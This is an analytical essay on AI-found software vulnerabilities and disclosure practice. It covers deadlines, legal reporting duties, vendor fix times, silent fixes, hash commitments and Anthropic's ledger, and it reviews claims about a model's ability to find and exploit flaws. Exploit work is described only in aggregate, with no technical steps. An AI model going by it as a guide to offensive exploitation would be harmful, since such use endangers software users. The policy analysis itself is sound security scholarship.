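In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from AI progress. It predicts that models will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to resolve, and gives this as a reason to leave disclosure timelines open. Both predictions could be right for different flaws. But OpenAI says little about the risk that an attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime, which has become harder to ignore.

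Others in the field disagree about how far to shorten deadlines. CERT/CC says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it doesn't use a 30-day deadline because 45 days is already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. Fox (2026), writing for the large Linux vendor Red Hat, makes a related argument in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not override a process built on human judgement and trust.

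Stanley, who coordinates reports for several open-source projects, was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found by AI, on the assumption that others could trivially find them too. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree, citing the kernel's developers and those of three programs that look up internet addresses (Coopersmith, 2026). GNOME considered the kernel's approach "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressure to fix a public flaw urgently.

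### Severity as a reason for a shorter deadline

Project Zero gives every flaw the same disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Vendors may reasonably choose to fix minor flaws later, but attackers can find those flaws in the meantime, and Project Zero wants its policy to reflect that. A single deadline is also easier to automate and avoids disputes over severity ratings.

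Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days to fix serious flaws than other flaws. The shorter deadline makes sense if the aim is to limit expected harm, which depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. It also partly answers the vendors' complaint about priorities, because the tightest deadline now falls on the flaws they should fix first. But serious flaws are also the most dangerous to publish unfixed, so Anthropic's approach relies on maintainers working faster.

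Project Zero says it only reports flaws of substantial severity, so it has little to gain from a second deadline, whereas Anthropic's models find everything from minor bugs to critical ones.

The deadline depends on severity, and Anthropic generally defers to maintainers who disagree with its rating, unless there is good evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Overworked maintainers could gain 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high. Even if maintainers rate flaws honestly, many that Claude rates high or critical could get the longer window, because Claude gives those ratings to far more findings than maintainers do.

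In Larkspur's case, the severity rating would determine whether the flaw became public before its fix. With a medium rating, the flaw would have a 45-day window ending on 15 May, the day the fix came out. A high rating would shorten the window to 30 days, and even with the 14-day extension it would end on 14 May, a day before the fix.

### Reports that passed their deadline

Anthropic's shorter deadlines will only matter if it enforces them, and it did not consistently enforce the old one. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, but did not say how many. It said it was giving the maintainers 30 more days and would then publish the reports on its dashboard. By then, all of them will be more than 120 days old. The 30 days are more than double the 14-day extension in Anthropic's policy,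 although the policy allows it to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

Zorz observes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

Garrity had already warned in June that ten undisclosed findings were past the 90-day limit and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic's public list had stood at 27 fixed findings since its launch nearly three weeks before. Garrity wrote that the next month would be the real test of whether the company followed its own policy. Anthropic didn't say in its November statement whether any of those 178 findings were still overdue. Any of the first ten that were still overdue would have been about eight months old by then.

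Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, accused Anthropic of missing its 90-day disclosure deadline. VulnCheck's own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, but that doesn't undermine the criticism, which was about whether Anthropic kept to its stated date. Schneier argued long ago that advance notice works because vendors expect the finder to publish. Maintainers who have seen Anthropic let a 90-day deadline pass have less reason to believe it will keep to a 30-day one.

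Anthropic's delay had some justification, however, because publishing the reports on time could have exposed users of projects whose maintainers were already struggling with the volume. It would have been better to publish the number of overdue reports and the reason for each extension, which would have shown the backlog without disclosing the flaws.

The Linux distributors' list has a better record. Openwall publishes the length of each embargo, and its statistics for January to October 2026 cover 139 reports with a median of 6.7 days, within the preferred 7. But in nine of the ten months, at least one embargo exceeded the 14-day maximum, sometimes only by hours. The longest lasted nearly 58 days. Its sender had asked for 90 days, and the report was described as "AI slop" in the message that made it public. A flaw in the kernel's encryption code stayed under embargo for almost 50 days, although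 the original plan was to publish within two weeks.

### Legal duties to tell governments

Finders choose their own disclosure deadlines, but some governments require companies to report vulnerabilities to officials. These reports are private, so officials can know about a flaw well before the public does.

The European Union's reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital parts, took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists smartwatches, baby monitors and apps as examples of such products. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product when it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out three steps: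 an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

If a manufacturer learns of such attacks at noon on 1 June and releases a fix on 10 June, its early warning is due by noon on 2 June, its notification by noon on 4 June and its final report by 24 June. The reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, which passes them on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the team can delay sharing them.

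These duties apply to few AI discoveries. They fall on manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, on organisations that support open-source projects, so the rules don't require an AI developer to report a flaw it finds in another company's product. The manufacturer has to report the flaw only if attackers are already using it. The system will therefore give European authorities no extra information about most of the thousands of findings under embargo.

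China's rules apply much earlier. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require suppliers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if no attack has happened. The regulations also restrict publication before a fix is available and bar people from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If an AI developer reports a flaw to a company covered by these rules, the Chinese government could learn of it within two days, while the public might wait another month or more.

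## How long vendors take to release a fix

The vendor decides how quickly to fix a flaw, even if the finder can choose when to publish it. Vendors took a median of 42 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported to them in 2026, with times ranging from the same day to 101 days. Much of that time is spent on testing and waiting for a release date, which AI has sped up less than the search for flaws.

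### From the report to a protected user

The vendor first reproduces the failure described in the report. Its engineers then design a fix and test that it doesn't break anything customers rely on. If the vendor releases updates on set dates, it holds the finished fix until the next one. After the release, makers of other products that reuse the code have to adopt the fix, and users have to install it.

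AI helps most with reproducing flaws and designing fixes. Microsoft writes in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that automation lets it assess severity and reproducibility faster, so findings tend to be ready to act on when they reach its engineers. *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (Endicott, 2026) describes MDASH, an AI system that looks for flaws in Windows, proposes fixes and helps validate the changes. Human engineers still do the final validation and decide what to release, according to Action1's *Patch Tuesday July 2026 Updates* (2026).

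Faster engineering doesn't always mean an earlier release. Suppose Larkspur puts out a new version on the 15th of each month. Its maintainers receive the report on 31 March, then spend 7 days reproducing the flaw, 10 designing a fix and 14 testing it. They finish on 1 May and wait 14 days for the next release, so users get the fix 45 days after the report. If AI had cut reproduction and design from 17 days to 4, the maintainers would have finished on 18 April, missed the April release by three days and still released the fix on 15 May. If they had also cut three days from testing, they would have made the April release and reduced the total from 45 days to 15.

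### Project Zero's reports in 2026

Project Zero keeps a public table of what it has reported, to whom, and when the vendor fixed it. On 3 November 2026, the table for that year's reports listed 57 as fixed, 44 as open and within their deadline, and 6 as overdue. The table covers the team's reports as a whole and is not a sample of AI discoveries. Project Zero doesn't state how it found each flaw, and Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, has a separate tracker. But vendors have to go through the same steps whoever found the flaw, so the table is still a good guide to how long those steps take.

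| Vendor | Fixed reports | Fix time (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType | 4 | 0–4 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 8–19 | 13.5 |
| Struktur | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 7–31 | 26 |
| Oracle | 5 | 36 | 36 |
| Adobe | 9 | 26–83 | 42 |
| Google | 6 | 12–95 | 43 |
| Apple | 11 | 20–73 | 60 |
| Samsung Mobile | 8 | 36–77 | 75.5 |
| Imagination | 4 | 84–101 | 85.5 |
| Samsung Semiconductor | 2 | 89–94 | 91.5 |
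| All | 57 | 0–101 | 42 |

Fix times can vary as much within a company as between companies. Google fixed three flaws in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, in 12 to 58 days, but took 85 and 95 days to fix two flaws in its Pixel phones. The slowest vendors in the table, Imagination and Samsung's semiconductor business, had flaws in graphics processors or the software that drives them. FreeType, a small open-source library for drawing text, was the fastest.

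The overall median depends on which vendors Project Zero examined. It will probably rise as vendors release the slower fixes, because 14 of Apple's open reports were already at least 68 days old.

Apple, Samsung Mobile, Oracle and Adobe account for 33 of the 57 fixes, which they released on only nine dates. Apple fixed eight flaws on 26 October, Samsung Mobile five on 6 October and Oracle five on 15 September. The fix times for Apple's eight flaws range from 46 to 62 days only because the reports arrived on different days.

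A vendor can also take very different amounts of time to fix bugs reported on the same day. Project Zero sent Apple 14 reports on 25 August. Apple fixed two on 14 September and two more on 26 October, and the other ten were still open on 3 November. Samsung Mobile received three reports on 3 August. It fixed one on 8 September and another on 6 October, and it missed the deadline for the third.

A vendor with a monthly schedule can release a fix very quickly if a report arrives at the right time. Project Zero reported a Windows flaw on 5 October, and Microsoft fixed it eight days later on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month, when it releases most of its security updates. If Microsoft had needed a few more days and held the fix until the next Patch Tuesday, the fix would have taken 36 days.

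Project Zero gave vendors 90 days, and that period had ended for 46 of the year's reports by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) in time and three more within 11 days after the deadline, but had not fixed the other six. The share fixed within the 90-day policy used to be higher, at 97.7% according to Willis (2020).

Six of the nine late reports concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, so we can't conclude that vendors in general have slowed down that much. Excluding those two products, vendors met the deadline for 36 of 39 reports, or 92%. Project Zero has also started focusing on chips and their drivers, which seem to take longer to fix.

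### Release schedules that vendors changed because of AI

If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits on average half the interval between releases. That is about 45 days for a quarterly schedule, 15 for a monthly one, 7 or 8 for a twice-monthly one and 3 or 4 for a weekly one. More frequent releases shorten this wait, which better engineering can't do, and several vendors moved to them in 2026.

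| Vendor | Earlier schedule | Schedule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Quarterly | Quarterly, with critical fixes monthly since May |
| Cisco | Monthly | Twice monthly since July |
| Adobe | Monthly | Twice monthly since 14 July |
| Mozilla | Less frequent | Nearly weekly since Firefox 150 in April |
| Microsoft | Monthly | Monthly, with more emergency releases expected |

Adobe concluded that a monthly patch schedule was no longer fast enough because its AI tools were finding more flaws, attackers had similar tools, and the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation was shrinking "from days to hours".

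Oracle, which uses Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models to search its own code, used to release fixes quarterly to customers who run its software themselves. It now also releases a smaller monthly update with critical fixes. According to Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, this update comes out on the third Tuesday of any month that has no quarterly release. Oracle fixed the five flaws that Project Zero reported 36 days later, on 15 September, which fits the new schedule. Under the old schedule, users would probably have waited until October.

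Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) reports that Cisco, which makes network equipment, went from monthly to twice-monthly announcements of fixes across its products. But the company expects to update each of its main operating systems only about once a quarter, apart from emergencies, so a fix for one of those systems could still wait up to three months.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), Mozilla began issuing security updates nearly every week, with three to five fixes each, after Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that were reportedly found during the Glasswing evaluation. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview to search open-source code in February, so Mozilla, a well-staffed project that made the work a priority, probably took no more than three months to fix any of the 271.

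Microsoft kept its monthly schedule and put more fixes into each release. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) reports 570 vulnerabilities in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, and attributes the growth to AI. The total reached 1,413 in October, according to Harper (*Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*, 2026). It stayed above 1,000 in November, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (*2カ月連続で脆弱性1,000件超え*, 2026).

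These totals are evidence that Microsoft can prepare far more fixes at once than it used to, but not that it prepares each one faster. In May, Microsoft said it had found a larger share of that month's flaws itself than in earlier months, many of them with AI. When a company finds a flaw in its own product, there is no outside report to show when it was found, so outsiders can't work out how long the fix took unless the company publishes the date of discovery.

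### The patch gap

More frequent releases help only if customers install them, and many businesses are slow to do so because they have to test each update on their own systems and schedule downtime. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports on a sample of business devices, fewer than half of which had installed an update two weeks after its release. Microsoft took 8 and 19 days to fix the two Windows flaws in Project Zero's table, so a customer can take about as long to install a fix as the vendor took to make it.

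How soon a fix is installed depends heavily on who runs the software. Oracle installs fixes automatically in the cloud services it manages. Customers who run an Oracle database themselves have to coordinate updates to the database, the operating system and other components. A customer who can update only once a quarter gains little from monthly releases, and may be at greater risk if each announcement helps attackers find the flaw. Cisco tells customers a week ahead which products a release will cover, to help them plan.

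Even after a supplier has a fix, users often have to wait before they can install it. A phone maker buys chips from one company and takes software from several others, and it has to put each supplier's fix through its own testing and release process. Tim Willis of Project Zero uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between a supplier having a fix and the maker of the finished product including it.

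FreeType's developers fixed four flaws within four days, but many phones and computers contain their own copy of the library. Owners of these devices are protected only when the manufacturer sends out an update with the new version. Imagination's fixes took 84 days or more, and manufacturers that use its graphics processors could start work on their own updates only after that.

Project Zero tries to record when each fix first reached a user's device, but that date is unknown for 46 of the 57 fixed reports. The other 11 concern products such as Windows and Chrome, whose makers send updates straight to users, and in all 11 the first device was protected on the day of the fix. There is no comparable public figure for the time from report to protection in products with longer supply chains. A fix time of four days for FreeType and one of 36 days for Oracle's software therefore don't measure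 quite the same thing.

### The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers have fixed

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for 97 of its 1,596 reports to open-source projects, or 6%. By 2 November, it knew of fixes for 629 of 5,087 reports, or 12%.

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed can be low because many of the reports are recent, even if maintainers aren't slow. Suppose a finder sends 10 reports a day and the recipients fix every flaw in exactly 45 days. After 50 days, the finder has sent 500 reports, but only the 50 from the first five days are old enough to have been fixed, so the share is 10%. After 100 days, 550 of the 1,000 reported flaws have been fixed, and the share is 55%. Anthropic's total grew by 3,491 reports between the two dates, so more than two thirds of the reports in the November figure were less than 164 days old.

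Even so, recent reports can't explain most of the shortfall. All 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were at least 164 days old on 2 November. If all 629 fixes had been for those reports, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them. The true share must be lower, since some fixes were surely for later reports.

Some of the 1,596, such as duplicates and false reports, never needed a fix. If that were true of a quarter of them, the upper limit would rise to 53%. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing. Even with any plausible allowance for both, the record is much worse than that of the vendors in Project Zero's table, who fixed 80% within 90 days.

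Unread reports account for only part of the difference. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports and had not responded to the other 1,452. At least 3,006 of the acknowledged reports remained unfixed, which Anthropic attributes to the time it takes to create patches. At curl, however, Stenberg has found that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. If other projects are like curl, many of the 3,006 are waiting for someone to examine them properly, and finders would save maintainers more time by making reports easy to check than by proposing fixes.

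Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed when the project releases a repaired version, so its count of 629 fixes doesn't account for the time other products take to adopt that version or users take to install it.

### Silent fixes

A vendor or maintainer can also repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, which is known as a silent fix. Maintainers may not have time to write one, or may see the flaw as an ordinary bug. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory.

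It isn't possible to calculate how many of Anthropic's findings maintainers have fixed silently. By November, those findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, together more than the 629 known fixes. But a single finding can have both, and some received an identifier before they were fixed, so subtracting either total from 629 wouldn't give the number of silent fixes.

A silent fix can lengthen the publication lag even when the repair is fast. If the Larkspur maintainers had released their fix on 15 May with a note that it "improves size checks", and never published an advisory, most people would have had no reason to think it repaired a vulnerability. The lag would have lasted until the developer published its analysis on 14 June, making it 105 days instead of 80. Anyone who worked out the flaw from the changed code before then would still not have known that an AI had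 found it.

Large vendors are now adopting policies that make some of their disclosures less detailed. Since July, Cisco has combined flaws with the same type of weakness into a single "umbrella" CVE record, which carries the severity score of the worst flaw. If its models found 40 flaws of one type and only one was critical, the public catalogue could show a single critical flaw. Cisco attributes the "multitudes of vulnerabilities" in its new security releases to advanced AI models, but the public doesn't know how many flaws those models found.

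Some flaws do not get their own advisory or CVE number. In a post explaining its policy, Cisco wrote that it would no longer publish separate advisories for some flaws that its own staff find and consider lower risk, even if it would previously have published one based on the severity score. It will instead point customers to the versions that contain security fixes, and may publish more information later. Adobe has warned that some releases with widespread fixes may not have a CVE number for each flaw.

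Vendors can reasonably choose not to publish a separate notice for each flaw when one update fixes hundreds. Customers mainly need to know that they should install the update soon, and hundreds of notices could bury the few that describe an urgent danger. Publishing less detail also gives unskilled attackers less help.

Withholding details about fixed flaws works badly for customers who can't update immediately, because they need to know which flaws affect them to decide which systems to protect first. Skilled attackers can still compare the old and new versions of the software to find what was fixed, and Microsoft notes that patches can now be studied faster. Withholding details may therefore hide more from defenders than from the most dangerous attackers.

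The public CVE catalogue has also become a poorer measure of how many flaws AI finds. The number of records rose sharply in 2026, but a vendor that finds hundreds of flaws with its own models may now add only a handful of entries.

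## Notices that a finding exists without saying what it is

During an embargo, a finder can announce that a vulnerability exists without giving its details. Google names the affected product, and Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of its report. Outsiders can use these notices to count findings that haven't reached the CVE catalogue, but they have to take the finder's word that each one is real.

### Naming the product within a week

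In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the vendor or project, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. Willis announced this policy, called Reporting Transparency, as a trial. According to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*, the first notices covered six flaws: two in Windows, one in Dolby's Unified Decoder and three in BigWave, apparently an internal Google product.

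Under this policy, the Larkspur developer would have published a notice by about 7 April, 43 days before the maintainers' advisory. Readers would have learned that Larkspur had a flaw and that the deadline was 29 June, but not that the flaw involved picture sizes. The publication lag would still have been 80 days, because the notice wouldn't have identified the flaw.

The notices are mainly for companies that build products from other people's software. A phone maker that sees one about its chip supplier can ask for the fix and set aside time to test it. Willis also wanted the public to be able to track how long a fix takes to reach users' devices, and whether it ever does.

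Google's Big Sleep also joined the trial, and a notice on its separate tracker shows that an AI system was involved. If Larkspur's developer had kept such a tracker, the public would have known about the AI's role by about day 37 instead of day 122. But the notices don't include a severity rating, and because they appear only after the report, they don't show how long Google took to check a finding.

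Willis describes a notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it leaves out technical details and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. He adds that everyone expects complex software to have flaws. This argument is convincing for Windows, but less so for a small, obscure program, which an attacker could decide is worth searching after seeing a notice. AI models have also made such searches cheaper since 2025. Willis accepts that vendors whose software nobody else builds on may get unwelcome attention for flaws only they can fix, but says these vendors account for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

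### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash. The Larkspur developer could therefore commit to its report without revealing it:

1. On 31 March, it saves the finished report as a file.
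2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-3-512, which produces a string of 128 characters.
3. It publishes the string that day and keeps the file secret.
4. On 14 June, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the developer had that exact file on 31 March.

To cheat, the developer would need two different reports with the same hash. With SHA-3-224, the shorter version Anthropic used in April 2026, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

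A short report is less safe, because an attacker can guess it. Suppose the Larkspur report contained only a file name and a type of mistake. If Larkspur has 2,000 files and there are 20 likely types of mistake, there are only 40,000 possible reports. A laptop could hash them all in about a second, and the one that matched the published hash would reveal where the flaw is. The developer can prevent this by adding random text to the report before hashing it. With 128 random bits, an attacker would have to try up to 2^128 versions of each guess. The developer later publishes the random text with the report so others can check the hash.

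Anthropic lists the fields in the documents it hashes, and none is random text added to prevent guessing. But an attacker would have to guess a long description word for word, along with an identifier that Anthropic keeps private until it reveals the finding. That is probably enough to protect most reports, but a random field would be easy to add and would protect the short ones too.

### What a matching hash proves

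A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that a model found it without human help. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, as far as readers could tell, the files behind its hashes "could be empty".

A finder could also hash a hundred guesses and later publish only the three that were right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from its public list, so readers can see how many remain unexplained. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public never learns what the hashed document claimed.

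Anthropic's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic computed the hash. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's page on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, gives a commitment date of 20 March 2026, but the hashed document contains its own creation date, 14 May, so Anthropic could not have computed its hash before then. The commitment time matches the recorded discovery time to the minute, which suggests that Anthropic copied one from the other. The discovery time is also doubtful because, according to the same page, Anthropic had sent the report to the maintainers a day earlier.

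A hash is reliable evidence only from the date of the earliest copy that someone outside the company holds. In the FreeBSD case, the project's own record of the fix, *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026), is better evidence. It shows that a developer wrote the fix on 24 March and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with the report.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes its hashes in a ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. It adds information to each entry in stages:

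| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | The hash and commitment date |
| Reported | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| Disclosure window closed | Also the identifier, project and type of flaw, normally with the hashed document |
| Withdrawn or marked duplicate before being revealed | Only the hash, commitment date and status |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counts 5,087 entries as disclosed, 217 as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. "Disclosed" means that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public. These counts add up to 28 more than the total number of entries, so some entries must fall into two categories. If the fixed findings are also counted as disclosed, about 189 entries are left for findings that Anthropic had hashed but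 not yet reported.

That is a tiny part of Anthropic's queue, and most findings in the queue have no public hash. If Anthropic published a hash of each candidate on the day a model produced it, outsiders could later verify how long each one had waited. At present they have to rely on the company's records.

The dashboard that accompanies the ledger also lists public advisories. Its 95 CVE records cover 91 distinct findings, because four findings have two records each, and its list of GitHub advisories adds seven more. The page therefore names 98 findings:

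98 ÷ 5,087 ≈ 1.9% of the vulnerabilities reported to maintainers

The full ledger identifies somewhat more findings, since some fixed flaws have no public advisory. Even if it names all 217 findings marked as fixed, the public can identify only 4.3% of what Anthropic has reported.

The revealed share has also grown slowly. Between the late August and November snapshots, ledger entries marked as fixed rose by only 15, from 202 to 217, while fixes Anthropic knew of rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Anthropic's 45-day wait after a fix accounts for some of the gap, and the shorter deadlines it has set for 2027 may narrow the gap.

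Garrity found other problems in September. The separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, but the main ledger had 82. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its "revealed" dates didn't show when the public could first see a finding. For instance, the FreeBSD page gives a reveal date of 2 June, but Garrity wrote a week after that date that the flaw was still missing from the ledger.

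### The claim of thousands of vulnerabilities

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026) that Anthropic had identified thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than the few they described. To support the undisclosed findings, they provided hashes of seven reports and eight demonstration exploits. They acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

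Critics said the evidence was far too thin for such a claim. *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026), an assessment from June, called the model's capability unverified and objected that Anthropic had published no reproduction steps with its announcement. It advised companies not to pay extra for the model until independent reviewers had checked the results. Fifteen hashes can't show that thousands of flaws exist, even if every file behind them is genuine.

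Anthropic argued that publishing details would have been irresponsible because more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic published so few hashes. It could have published one for every finding without helping attackers. The files behind those hashes could have been empty too, but outsiders could have checked each file as its embargo ended and known how many had yet to be revealed.

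Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with a link to the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline is no later than 20 August. The post still displays all 15 hashes, and its only recorded edit, on 9 April, updated the author list, so Anthropic has apparently not replaced them, although some of the flaws may have become public elsewhere. The post also describes a flaw that lets a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, but it doesn't name the software. The ledger now includes what looks like the same flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines.

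Readers can't match the April hashes to the ledger themselves, because the ledger uses a different hash function. The ledger also covers only open-source software, so it can't settle the April claims about closed-source browsers and operating systems.

### Testing the claim against severity ratings

The best evidence since April comes from the outside firms that review findings for Anthropic. By November, the dashboard compared their severity ratings with Claude's for 1,868 findings:

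| Severity | Claude's rating | Outside firms' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 189 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,222 |
| Medium | 404 | 402 |
| Low | 34 | 55 |

The firms rated 1,411 of these findings high or critical, almost as many as Claude did (1,430). They had also confirmed roughly 4,100 other findings that the comparison leaves out. If only one in seven of those is high or critical, the total is about 2,000. The claim of "thousands" is therefore very likely true by now, even allowing for duplicates. It's harder to say whether it was true on 7 April, because the November figures include later discoveries and other Claude models.

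The claim about critical flaws looks weaker. By April, the firms had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's rating on 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, Anthropic would have more than a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities. Overall agreement did hold, at 88% in November, but most of it came from findings that Claude rated high severity. The firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. They also gave critical ratings to 19 findings that Claude had rated lower, which brought their total to 189. At that ratio, a thousand critical ratings from Claude would correspond to about 630 from the firms.

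The firms may also rate severity too high. Anthropic records Claude's rating on the report before outside review, so reviewers may see it and lean towards it. By September, maintainers had rated only about half of the findings they assessed as high or critical. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, which may explain part of the difference. The findings they have rated are also a small and probably unrepresentative group.

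### Whether the FreeBSD flaw was new

The FreeBSD flaw was one of the few April findings that Anthropic could describe in full. It had been in the code for 17 years and allowed an attacker on the network to take complete control of some file servers. Carlini and colleagues presented it as a discovery by Mythos Preview. They also argued that a model can't have found a flaw by remembering its training data if nobody knew the flaw existed.

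Ottenheimer called the finding "recall, not discovery". According to this account, MIT fixed the mistake in its own version of the code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed code from a University of Michigan implementation in 2008 and never applied the fix. The model could therefore have learned about the mistake from the MIT fix and recognised it in FreeBSD.

If that history is right, Anthropic's argument has a gap, because a flaw can be unknown in one program even though a fix for the same mistake has been public elsewhere for years. The history doesn't show that the model remembered the fix, though, and Ottenheimer says only that the result is "consistent with" that explanation.

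The flaw was new to FreeBSD's users, who had no fix until Anthropic reported it. Finding old mistakes in copied code helps both defenders and attackers, even if the model does it from memory. The finding is weaker evidence that the model can discover kinds of mistakes it has never seen. Remembering a repair also would not explain how the model built a working exploit, which was the larger part of Anthropic's claim.

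Ottenheimer also points to people who reproduced the finding with cheaper models. AISLE, a security company, reported that all eight open-weight models it tried could detect the flaw, including one priced at $0.11 per million tokens. These results support the view that the flaw is real and that models other than Mythos Preview can recognise it. But the testers already knew there was something to find, so the results don't show that the cheaper models would have found it first. Niels Provos, who wrote the OpenBSD code in which Mythos Preview found another old flaw, provides stronger evidence. He reproduced that finding and also found previously unknown flaws using cheaper models, so hindsight can't explain all of the results.

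Anthropic's claim that the model worked alone is harder to check. Carlini and colleagues say that no human took part in finding or exploiting the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. In the hashed report, Carlini told the maintainers that an LLM had found the bug but that he had validated it himself and written the email. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can check a finding without helping to make it. But the hash covers only the finished report. Anthropic could make such claims testable by also hashing the full record of the model's session and publishing that record once the fix is out.

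## Why AI developers withhold or advertise offensive findings

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public or disclose details of the unfixed flaws, which made up more than 99% of those found. A developer in this position has reasons both to publicize its findings and to withhold them. Some of these reasons appear in the developer's own documents, while critics, rivals and reporters have inferred others.

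### From first use to announcement

Anthropic staff received an early version of the model on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Signs during training had suggested unusually strong abilities, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's search of open-source code also began in February, so it probably started in the last five days of the month.

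The public learned of the model because Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable file store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the draft's contents on the evening of 26 March. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a model with "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity, among other things.

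| Date (2026) | Day | Event | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff receive an early version | Nothing |
| 24 March | 28 | FreeBSD's developers fix a flaw the model found | That an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw |
| 26 March | 30 | The draft announcement leaks | That the model exists and worries its developer |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model | Test results and a few flaws in detail |
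| 9 June | 105 | Anthropic releases a Mythos-class model to the public | How a similar model performs in outsiders' own tests |

Anthropic hasn't published the date on which it first saw what the model could do, but the table sets limits on the capability lag:

longest: 24 February to 7 April = 42 days

shortest: 24 March to 7 April = 14 days

The upper limit assumes that tests during training hadn't already revealed the ability. The lower limit holds because FreeBSD's developers already had Anthropic's report when they wrote their fix. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues described what they had found "over the past month", so the true figure is probably between a month and six weeks. If the leak counts as public disclosure, the limits fall to 2 and 30 days, though the leak gave no evidence for its claims.

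In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. This was accurate, since Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview when the March statement was published, so anyone who took the statement to describe the best existing AI was badly out of date.

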